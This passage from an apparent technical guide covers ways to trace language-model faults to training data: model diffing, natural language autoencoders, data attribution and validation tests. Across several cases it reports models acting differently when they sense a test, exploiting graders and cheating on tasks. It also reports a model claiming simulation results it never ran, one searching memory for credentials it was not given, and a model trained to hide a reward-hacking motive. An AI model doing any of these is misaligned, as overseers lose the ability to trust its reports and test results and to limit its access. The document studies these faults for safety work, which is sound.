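BatchTopK can still miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models fine-tuned to have known peculiarities. Two BatchTopK baselines each succeeded on only four of the ten, where success meant finding a latent that passed a causal test. Delta-Crosscoder biases the dictionary towards differences between the original and fine-tuned models.

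A tool that is more sensitive to differences may also report ones that don't exist. The researchers therefore ran a null test on models with no meaningful difference between them, and no group of latents stood out. An engineer can run a similar test with any diffing tool by comparing the good checkpoint with a copy of it after a little harmless fine-tuning. Changes in the faulty model are worth investigating only if they are clearly larger than the changes in that copy.

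Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models, which could help when no good checkpoint exists. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens. It used steering to test the features that seemed relevant to behaviour. Unrelated models differ in many more ways than two checkpoints of the same model, so a difference between them is much weaker evidence of a particular fault.

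### Checkpoint comparison at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a pre-release safety check that compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten features whose activation rose most included several for fake, fictional or machine-generated text. One set of measurements covered only the prompts, so the rise there could not have come from the model's own remarks about being in a test.

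The ranking also contained a lot of noise. High-ranking features included ones for word fragments and for the colons in structured data. On ordinary chat questions, the largest changes were mostly in features for the format of the conversation. Researchers had to pick out the meaningful features by reading them.

Anthropic then suppressed these features and other directions related to test awareness. In 100 tempting scenarios, the unmodified model had said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it had never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misconduct to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features caused none. Recognising the tests had therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour, and Anthropic concluded that its tests might underestimate misconduct in real use. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved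 no more often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time.

Anthropic also used a method that compares only the models' output scores:

amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

In the locker example, suppose that 47 leads 31 by 1.0 before fine-tuning and by 0.2 afterwards. The fine-tuned model still correctly answers 47. With α = 1, the lead becomes 0.2 + (0.2 − 1.0) = −0.6, so the amplified model answers 31, which reveals the shift. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests more often and earlier.

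Anthropic found nothing particularly concerning when it ran the same kind of feature comparison on Claude Opus 4.6. It reports that features for factual accuracy and uncertainty became more active on honesty tests, while features for science-fiction AIs became less active on tests of misconduct. Both changes fit the aims of the training. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active on many kinds of test, which Anthropic does not explain. Anthropic found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

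A sparse autoencoder can also miss a change. In June 2026, Anthropic reported on whether a version of Claude Mythos 5 recognised during training that a grader would score its work. Sparse autoencoders could not measure this, perhaps because they had no feature for such a complex idea. Using a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, Anthropic found that this awareness grew over training, mainly in coding tasks whose graders were easier to exploit. Probes also indicated that it was more common in those tasks.

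Suppressing the awareness lowered the reward and reduced habits such as pointing out that the model had followed the user's instructions. The model had apparently learned these habits partly to get higher scores from the grader. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes using written descriptions of activations to investigate suspicious transcripts, mostly from an early checkpoint. In one transcript, the model reported results from a simulation it had never run, and the descriptions indicated that it had internally represented those results as invented.

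Comparing features was less successful for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that sometimes took reckless actions to complete a task. Anthropic found that cheating on tasks and exceeding the user's instructions had increased during post-training, but could not attribute this to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and how much a feature had risen was not clearly related to how strongly steering it affected behaviour.

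Steering could also be misleading. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code made the model use ordinary methods instead. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then classed the action as dangerous and refused. An engineer who had only tried strengthening the feature might have concluded that it protected against the behaviour.

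Searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour was much simpler and sometimes worked better. This way, the researchers found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour.

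## Tracing a fault to the training data, labels or rewards

The researchers could search Claude Mythos Preview's training data because they knew which phrases and commands to look for. Many faults aren't tied to particular phrases. A model that flatters its users, for example, does so in ordinary words, and a training set can hold hundreds of thousands of examples. Looking at the activations can narrow the search by suggesting what kind of example to look for.

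### English prompts answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" seemed the obvious cause.

Anthropic read the activations at each word with a tool that describes them in text. The description mentioned Russian at "next", the sixth word of the prompt and well before "vodka". An SAE feature for Russia also became active there. At "sitting", also before "vodka", the description included the phrase "broken English, likely translated from Russian". When Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

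They examined five conversations that each switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the language of the coming reply long before the reply began, and they hardly ever named any other foreign language. The tool was therefore not just naming foreign languages at random.

The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language, so the researchers considered what kind of training example would make this useful. They suspected that some fine-tuning examples had been prepared incorrectly, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. On such an example, the model can lower its loss by guessing the language of the response from the English prompt, where the only clues are the subject and traces of the translation. The researchers looked in the fine-tuning data and found examples of this kind.

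This is good evidence for the cause, because the researchers used the activations to predict an unusual fault in the data before they found it. A second run without the faulty examples would have tested the link directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe one.

### How activations become text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it compresses each activation into a short text instead of a list of active latents. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

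1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces an activation ĥ.

Training makes the two activations as similar as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns from the gradient of this loss in the usual way. The gradient can't pass through written words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. To measure the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the share of variance explained:

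FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. So that the verbalizer would start with sensible English, the researchers first trained it on summaries of texts written by another Claude model. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as their scores improved. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning, not in a hidden code.

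The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The Russian finding met both conditions, and the SAE feature supported it independently.

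An activation oracle, by contrast, answers questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. It is convenient when an engineer has a precise question, but the question can suggest an answer. An oracle may make a plausible guess when asked "Is the user Russian?", whereas an NLA that mentions Russian has had no such prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could change an oracle's test scores by about 10%.

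Anthropic called the tool that read the Russian prompt an activation oracle in February 2026, but it wrote free-form descriptions instead of answering questions. That made it much closer to what the company published in May as an NLA.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, recommends confirming an NLA's descriptions with other methods. It also warns that NLAs take a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. This is practical for a few puzzling transcripts but not for monitoring a whole training run.

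### A wrong label that the model memorised

"Answer thrashing" is Anthropic's name for the behaviour described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept solving a geometry problem correctly but giving the wrong answer. In the transcript, the model correctly derives S = 24 from −½S = −12, writes 48, notices the mistake, and writes 48 again. At one point it comments, "I keep writing 48 by accident."

The output alone is consistent with at least two explanations. The model may be making a mistake in the last step of the calculation, or it may have memorised 48 as the answer to this problem. The first would call for more algebra training, and the second for checking the label.

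An attribution graph suggested that the model had recalled the answer from memory. It traced the final 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active on the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. A written description of the activation at one token of the statement included the words "the standard answer is 48". Both findings fit the wrong label in the training data, which had led to the model getting a higher reward for answering 48.

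Reinforcement learning can produce such a memory without showing the model the label. Suppose the model answers 24 in 95% of attempts and makes various slips that lead to 48 in the other 5%. Only the attempts that end in 48 earn the reward, so the update makes everything in them more likely. The slips differ between attempts, but the problem statement and the final answer are always the same, so the link between those two probably grows strongest over many updates.

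Answer thrashing may be a useful way to find wrong labels, because Anthropic often saw it on problems that had them. An engineer could search the training logs for problems where the written reasoning repeatedly reaches one answer and the final line gives another. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in the transcripts with answer thrashing, but it would be a poor detector by itself because it was also active in many long pieces of reasoning that showed no sign of distress.

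The search would miss most memorised answers. If the label is right, the memory and the calculation agree, and the transcript looks normal.

### Scoring every training example

If the activations do not suggest a particular kind of example, the engineer can score the whole training set using training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. The engineer can then read the highest-scoring examples first.

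The classic method is the influence function. It estimates how the behaviour would change if training gave slightly more weight to one example z:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here φ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of "31" after the locker prompt. Its gradient with respect to the weights is ∇φ, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example z. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, which limits how far the weights would move.

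Suppose a model has only two weights, ∇φ is (2, −1), and H is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. A mislabelled example with a loss gradient of (−0.3, 0.1) has an influence of 0.7, so training on it makes "31" more likely. A correct example with a gradient of (0.2, −0.1) has an influence of −0.5.

For a language model, H is far too large to compute exactly, and even approximations are slow. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that the effect of one example is spread so thinly over billions of weights that noise can hide it. The paper proposes using gradients of the activations instead.

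Influence functions also tend to favour examples that merely resemble the test answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple search for shared words matched or beat influence functions at finding the source of a fact. If φ is the probability of one flattering sentence, examples with similar wording can outrank examples that teach flattery in other words.

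Their solution is to let φ measure a concept. They take a direction v that represents flattery, for example from a probe or an SAE, and calculate each example's influence on the activation along v. They also derive two shortcuts that need no gradients:

score 1 = v · (a_training − a_own)

score 2 = v · a_training

Here a_training is the activation for the response in the training set, and a_own is the activation for the response the model would have written. With score 1, an example ranks highly if its response is more flattering than the model's own. Score 2 is faster to compute because the model does not have to write a response, but can give high scores to examples that teach the model nothing new.

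Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,160 seconds with influence functions and 1,170 with the full concept method. The shortcuts took 142 and 57 seconds.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on datasets such as bad medical advice and insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had a language model judge how malicious its answers were. The full concept method worked best, and the shortcuts often did about as well as influence functions. However, half the examples in each dataset were deliberately bad, whereas the harmful examples in a real training set may be a small minority that nobody has labelled.

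### Three rankings of the OLMo 2 data

The interpretability company Goodfire tested data attribution on a fault that arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but complied with them after DPO if the prompt included a formatting instruction. For example, both checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of attempts.

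Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how the researchers searched the 378,000 preference pairs for the cause. They calculated two kinds of difference, both from the activations of the SFT checkpoint:

behaviour difference = a(response after DPO) − a(response after SFT)

pair difference = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response)

They averaged the behaviour difference over 150 prompts that triggered the fault and ranked all the training pairs by how closely each pair's own difference matched the direction of that average. Adding the averaged direction to the SFT model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the prompt contained a formatting instruction, so the direction captured this specific fault.

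In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or offensive request and the rejected one refused. One prompt, for instance, asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The researchers compared this ranking with two others:

| Ranking method | What it measures for each pair | Cost for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well the difference in activations matches the change in behaviour | About $30 |
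| Gradient-based | How well the gradient matches the gradients of examples of the fault | About $320 |
| Language model as judge | How much more toxic the accepted response is than the rejected one | About $500 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than the judge or the gradient method achieved. Those two did better when the fewest pairs were removed, so an engineer who only wants to inspect a short list by hand might prefer one of them.

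The $30 also excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Goodfire generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 responses to each from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction. A language model then scored all of the roughly 3.2 million responses. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so the probe keeps its cost advantage over that method. The judge needed none of this preparation and may well have been cheaper overall.

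Many of the top-ranked pairs seemed to have their labels reversed. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs reduced the fault by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. The mistakes may come from how Ai2, the non-profit institute behind OLMo, created the labels. Several language models answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the accepted response. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily score a 50-word smear above a refusal.

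The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping all the data written by four of the 20 models that had supplied responses. This result deserves some caution because it appears to be the best of four. The researchers tried four ways of choosing the models, and each picked a different set.

A ranking always has top examples, even if the fault has another cause, so the evidence comes from retraining without them. Goodfire also retrained after removing the same number of pairs at random, to check that the improvement didn't come simply from having less data. The ranking still doesn't explain why the model learned to comply from the harmful pairs, even though the dataset also contained similar requests where the accepted response was the refusal.

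### Predicting faults before training

All these methods start from a fault that someone has already noticed. In June 2026, Goodfire published a method called predictive data debugging, which finds faults in a preference dataset before a model is trained on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tests the method mainly on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for Olmo 3.

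Whatever consistently separates accepted from rejected responses is what the model will probably learn from DPO. The method looks for these differences among SAE features:

1. The engineer passes every accepted and rejected response through the model and its sparse autoencoder, and records which features are active.
2. A program groups features that tend to be active together, because a single behaviour such as refusal may involve many narrow features.
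3. It also groups the preference pairs by topic, without considering which response was the accepted one.
4. For each topic and each group of features, it measures whether the features favour the accepted response more than they do in the rest of the data.
5. A language model writes a short description of the strongest results, and the engineer reads the examples behind them.

Step 4 uses a simple count. For each feature in a pair, the score is 1 if the feature is active only on the accepted response, −1 if it is active only on the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. With u as the average score over the group of features,

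Δ = (average u within the topic) − (average u in the rest of the data)

In an invented example about crime stories, a refusal feature is active on 10% of accepted responses and 70% of rejected ones, so the average u is −0.6. If the feature is equally common in accepted and rejected responses on other topics, Δ is also −0.6, and DPO should make the model refuse requests for such stories less often. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data matters because accepted responses may be longer, which would make many features look preferred on every topic.

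A second version of the method groups the prompts by their features to find what each group teaches the model. This helps to distinguish good lessons from bad ones, since a model should usually refuse dangerous requests but not harmless requests for advice.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the study, highlights an R² of 0.9 between prediction and result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO, and compared the predicted change in each group of features with the observed change.

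An R² of 0.9 means that the predictions account for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed, not that the method finds 90% of faults. The test covers only behaviour that the SAE has features for, on prompts from the training data. Broad changes in style or tone, which affect many responses, are also easier to predict than rare ones.

The second version of the method, which makes predictions for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the small size of many prompt groups, which often contain only about 260 pairs, or roughly 0.1% of the data. Many of the strangest faults affect only small groups of prompts like these.

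Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells to companies that train models. However, outsiders can check much of the work because the dataset is public. According to Ai2 (2026), the study relied on access to individual preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and a standard set of evaluations. Few companies publish all of these for their models.

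*From Data to Behavior* proposes averaging a dataset's activations and adding the average to the activations of a model that has not yet been fine-tuned on that dataset. The model may then show the behaviour that fine-tuning would produce. The method predicted unintended behaviour in three models and took about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning. It could serve as a quick first check, while Goodfire's method also points to the examples responsible.

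### Faults found, and faults fixed

Dolci's most serious fault was that training on it made models less safe. The method predicted that DPO would weaken refusals, and in tests the trained models did comply with more harmful requests. Many of the preference pairs responsible presented the request as fiction. One had a prompt that cast the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and requested help finding a drug dealer. The accepted response complied, and the rejected one was a refusal.

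Ai2 accepts that these examples contributed, but says Goodfire traced only part of the regression to them. This seems right, because a general shift towards helpfulness could also weaken refusals, and after DPO the models refused fewer harmless requests too.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies. Filtering removes the responsible pairs. Reward shaping keeps the pairs but subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept:

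r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Across models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the general improvement from DPO. A larger penalty can train the model against an unwanted behavior, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning it.

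Other faults were harder to fix. When users asked for help with sensitive subjects, DPO made the model provide many more links, almost all of which it had invented. The best remedy reduced the number of links significantly, but not to the level before DPO.

DPO also taught the model to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. General tests of flattery showed almost no change, so an engineer relying on them would have missed the problem. The remedies reduced the praise on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that flattery about physics overlaps too much with other behaviour, such as ordinary politeness, for a penalty to target it alone.

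A third case had a cause outside the preference data. Dolci contained pairs that rewarded crude fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The researchers filtered out these examples by searching for typical phrases, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data, so DPO had probably strengthened a tendency the model already had. An engineer should therefore also search the earlier training stages when removing the suspected examples has little effect.

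Sometimes each training example is correct, but the dataset lacks other examples the model needs. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) investigates models that reject true statements. Their training data included examples of rejecting false statements, from which the models learned to reject too broadly. Removing those examples reduced the fault, and so did adding examples in which the model accepts true statements. Adding examples is often better because the model still learns what the original ones were meant to teach. Such imbalances are easy to overlook because post-training data comes from many sources, each with its own purpose, and developers may never check the combined set.

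### OpenAI's goblins

Engineers can also trace a fault to its source without looking inside the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures far too often. The published account relies on model outputs, ChatGPT usage data and reward scores, and does not mention activations.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. Its use increased further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked at where the word appeared. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Mentions per response were about 78 times as common with this personality as without it.

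This pointed to the training for that personality. OpenAI compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing responses to the same task rules out that some tasks lead to both more mentions of creatures and higher scores. But a response that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too, and the playfulness may have earned the higher reward. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of the playfulness, an engineer could replace "goblin" with a neutral word, leave the rest of the response unchanged, and score it again. The 76.2% figure measures how often these responses received a higher reward, not how much higher it was.

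The Nerdy reward could not directly explain why goblins also appeared in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked the word "goblin" during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that its use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The habit had apparently spread from conversations with the instructions to those without them. It could then reinforce itself, because OpenAI used some model-written responses as fine-tuning data for later models. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

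OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered the creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigation found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

### When a search of outputs is enough

The goblin investigation worked because the fault involved a distinctive word that a program could count. The word appeared mostly in one product setting, and OpenAI could compare reward scores for responses with and without the word. When a fault has these properties, an engineer should start with the outputs, since counting words takes almost no effort and needs no interpretation.

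Simpler searches might also have found some of the faults that were found through activations. A program that compares the languages of each prompt and its response could have flagged the faulty examples behind the Russian replies. It would also have flagged legitimate translation tasks, but an engineer could have told them apart by reading a sample. For answer thrashing, an engineer could have had several models solve each training problem and looked for labels that matched none of their answers.

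Activations are most useful when a symptom could have several causes, each requiring a different search. In the Russian case, they pointed to signs of translation rather than "vodka". In the geometry problem, they distinguished a memorised answer from a calculation mistake, so Anthropic knew to check the label.

They also help when no particular word marks the fault. Flattery about physics has no telltale word like "goblin", and nobody would think to search a dataset for it. A language model could read all 260,000 pairs and look for suspicious patterns, but it could only predict which of them another model will learn. Goodfire argues that its method measures this directly, because it uses the concepts that the model itself represents. The OLMo 2 results only partly support this argument. The probe did best when the researchers removed many examples, but a judge that looked only for toxic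 responses did better when they removed few.

Goodfire's method might not have caught the goblins in time, because it needs a fixed set of preference pairs, and in reinforcement learning the model writes new responses throughout training. An engineer could work around this by sampling responses before the run, scoring them with the planned reward, and treating high scorers as accepted and low scorers as rejected. Goodfire has so far tested its predictions only on DPO, and lists reinforcement learning among its plans.

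## Checking that a diagnosis is right

Suppose the engineer searches the locker model's DPO data and finds 400 pairs in which the accepted response gives the last number in a list. This suggests a complete explanation, in which the pairs strengthened a feature for "last number in the list" and that feature makes the model answer "31". The explanation may still be wrong, because a search through thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of training examples will nearly always turn up something that seems to fit.

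### Five tests

The engineer can test the diagnosis in five ways, starting with the cheapest:

1. The finding disappears in a network with the same architecture and random weights. If a probe or feature looks just as convincing there, it reveals nothing about what training did.
2. The finding holds on new data, such as names, numbers and sentence patterns that the engineer did not use in the search.
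3. Changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour. Subtracting the feature's direction should bring back "47", and subtracting random directions of the same size should not.
4. The diagnosis predicts something that nobody has checked yet. If the model copies the last number from any list, it should also make mistakes with lists of prices or bus routes.
5. Repairing the cause and retraining removes the fault. After the engineer drops the 400 pairs and repeats DPO, the model answers 47.

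Only the fifth test needs a new training run, and the others can rule out a bad explanation without one. The idea that GPT-2 confused house keys with encryption keys did badly on the second test, because the suspected latent ranked first in only one of five new sets of sentences. The third test didn't support the idea either. The explanation for Claude's Russian replies passed the fourth test, because the researchers predicted the badly translated training examples before they found them. The multiplication diagnosis passed the fifth test.

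The engineer should also retrain after dropping the same number of pairs at random, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, ideally with several random seeds, because results can vary by chance between runs. If the fault remains after the repair, the diagnosis may still be partly right, because an earlier training stage may have taught the same behaviour, as happened with the fan fiction in Dolci.

### The dead salmon

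In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis tested thousands of places separately and didn't correct for the false positives that so many tests produce. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty gives a positive result by chance.

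*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution methods and circuit searches all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the explanations cannot describe a learned mechanism.

Some of these false findings are easy to prevent. If an engineer tests 32,768 latents at the 5% threshold, about 1,600 will pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests.

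The correction does not help when a result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give. For this case, the paper proposes a test that uses random networks as the baseline. The engineer gives B copies of the network new random weights, runs the whole analysis on each copy, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

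Suppose a probe finds Ben's locker number 74% of the time. If none of 20 random networks reaches 74%, p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If two reach it, p is 3/21, or 0.14, and the result is not significant.

Twenty random networks are too few if the engineer tests all 32 layers separately. The corrected threshold is then 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which requires at least 639 random networks. Comparing the real model's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires far fewer, because it is only one test.

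### What training adds to a random network

The paper applied its test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks. In the second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

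The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, and only the layers above them had random weights. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers predicted location significantly better than the random ones, so they had added some information about it.

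BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment despite these results, because a word such as "awful" already carries it and random layers pass much of it on. The test measures what training added, which is usually what matters for debugging.

Random weights are a weak baseline for a fault that arose during fine-tuning, because a working model will beat them on most tasks. The paper suggests alternatives, including shuffled labels, a single block with new random weights, and partly trained checkpoints. For the locker model, the best comparison is the SFT checkpoint, which still answers correctly. If the "last number in the list" feature is just as strong in that checkpoint, its strength alone can't explain what DPO changed.

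### Two explanations that both fit

Interventions can also support a wrong explanation. The paper gives a tiny example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so it always equals X.

One engineer ablates B by setting it to 0. The output is still correct, so the engineer concludes that A produces it. Another engineer ablates A and concludes the same about B. Both explanations reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, and they are equally simple, so an engineer can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

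A different experiment can settle the question. With X at 0, the engineer forces A to 1, and the network outputs 1. If B alone determined the output, it would have stayed at 0. Forcing B to 1 instead also produces an output of 1, which rules out the explanation that A alone determines the output, so only an explanation that includes both components fits all the results.

The paper calls this overdetermination, and considers it a deeper problem than statistical noise because more data of the same kind does not help. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiment will distinguish between the explanations, so the paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits. If A and B each produce the fault independently, repairing only A leaves the fault unchanged.

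### Planted faults

Researchers can test whether a method identifies real causes by planting a fault and seeing if the method finds it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) did this with attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's prediction. It tested four faults: backgrounds that gave away the label, mislabelled training examples, layers reset to random weights, and test images unlike the training data.

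The maps revealed that a network relied on the background, but they did not reliably distinguish mislabelled examples from normal ones. This makes sense because a map shows which parts of an image the network used for its prediction, not whether the label is right. A network that has memorised "cat" as the label for a picture of a dog may still rely on the pixels that show the dog, so its map can look normal.

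Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to identify defective models using attribution maps. The participants failed, and relied mainly on the models' predictions instead of the maps. A method can therefore reveal a fault to researchers who planted it without helping anyone else find it.

A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), points out that the earlier study assumed the misleading background was already known. Attribution methods seemed to work poorly when people did not know what misleading signal to look for.

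Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known peculiarity. It recreated three versions of one model organism using training data generated by a different process. The logit lens and steering revealed the peculiarity less clearly in all the new versions, though the size of the drop varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed. A good score on one planted fault is therefore weak evidence that an interpretability method will find another.

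### Goblins planted on purpose

Bhalla and colleagues planted a version of OpenAI's goblin fault in Llama 3.1 8B. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they created new pairs in which the accepted response mentioned goblins and the rejected one did not. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated questions.

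They planted four other traits in the same way: cheerfulness, avoidance of conflict, formality and overconfidence. They then repeated DPO on the altered data with four different repairs:

| Repair | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a penalty for the trait from the reward | Substantial reduction, fairly consistent across traits |
| Steering during training | Adds the trait's direction to the activations, so the weights have less reason to learn it | Substantial reduction, fairly consistent across traits |
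| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, so the model learns to show it only on request | Substantial reduction, fairly consistent across traits |
| Token filtering | Leaves out the tokens that express the trait | Less reliable for broad traits, such as formality, that do not depend on particular words |

This experiment tests the repairs better than it tests the search for the cause. Bhalla and colleagues found the direction for each trait using a separate set of responses written with and without that trait, so they had to know the trait already. Goodfire reports that its data-debugging method also identified the goblins, but a fault in 5% of the data should be much easier to notice than the real faults in Dolci, some of which came from about 0.1% of the pairs.

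Methods that worked on planted traits also did not always work on real faults. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to restore the refusals that DPO had weakened, inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so they dropped it. Their first attempt at steering made the refusal direction less effective. Steering worked better when they applied it to the rejected responses, because those contained the refusals that DPO was teaching the model to avoid.

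### An audit for a hidden motive

A harder test of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented academic paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's responses in reinforcement learning. According to the documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

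In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated a model with this motive without knowing what the motive was. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke unusual behaviour, and analysis of the training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the teams' success depended on access to the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent succeeded only if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented reward-model biases; noticing the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

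The NLA therefore made success at least four times as likely, but about six in seven audits still failed. A failed audit is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden motive, and an audit would find it 13% of the time if it existed. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 47%.

Repeating the audit would help if the attempts were independent. Ten attempts with a 13% success rate each would have a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate. But attempts with the same tools may keep failing for the same reason. The engineer would also have to use the five tests to work out which of the ten reports was right.

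The NLA helped agents connect odd habits to their common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. An NLA's output also depended on the layer it was trained on. One trained on a later layer described particular biases but did not mention reward models.

Searching the training data sometimes worked as well as using the NLA. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents that also had the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data did worse, because they mostly searched those first. An engineer with access to the training data should therefore search the data from every stage before building an NLA.

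### Checking written explanations

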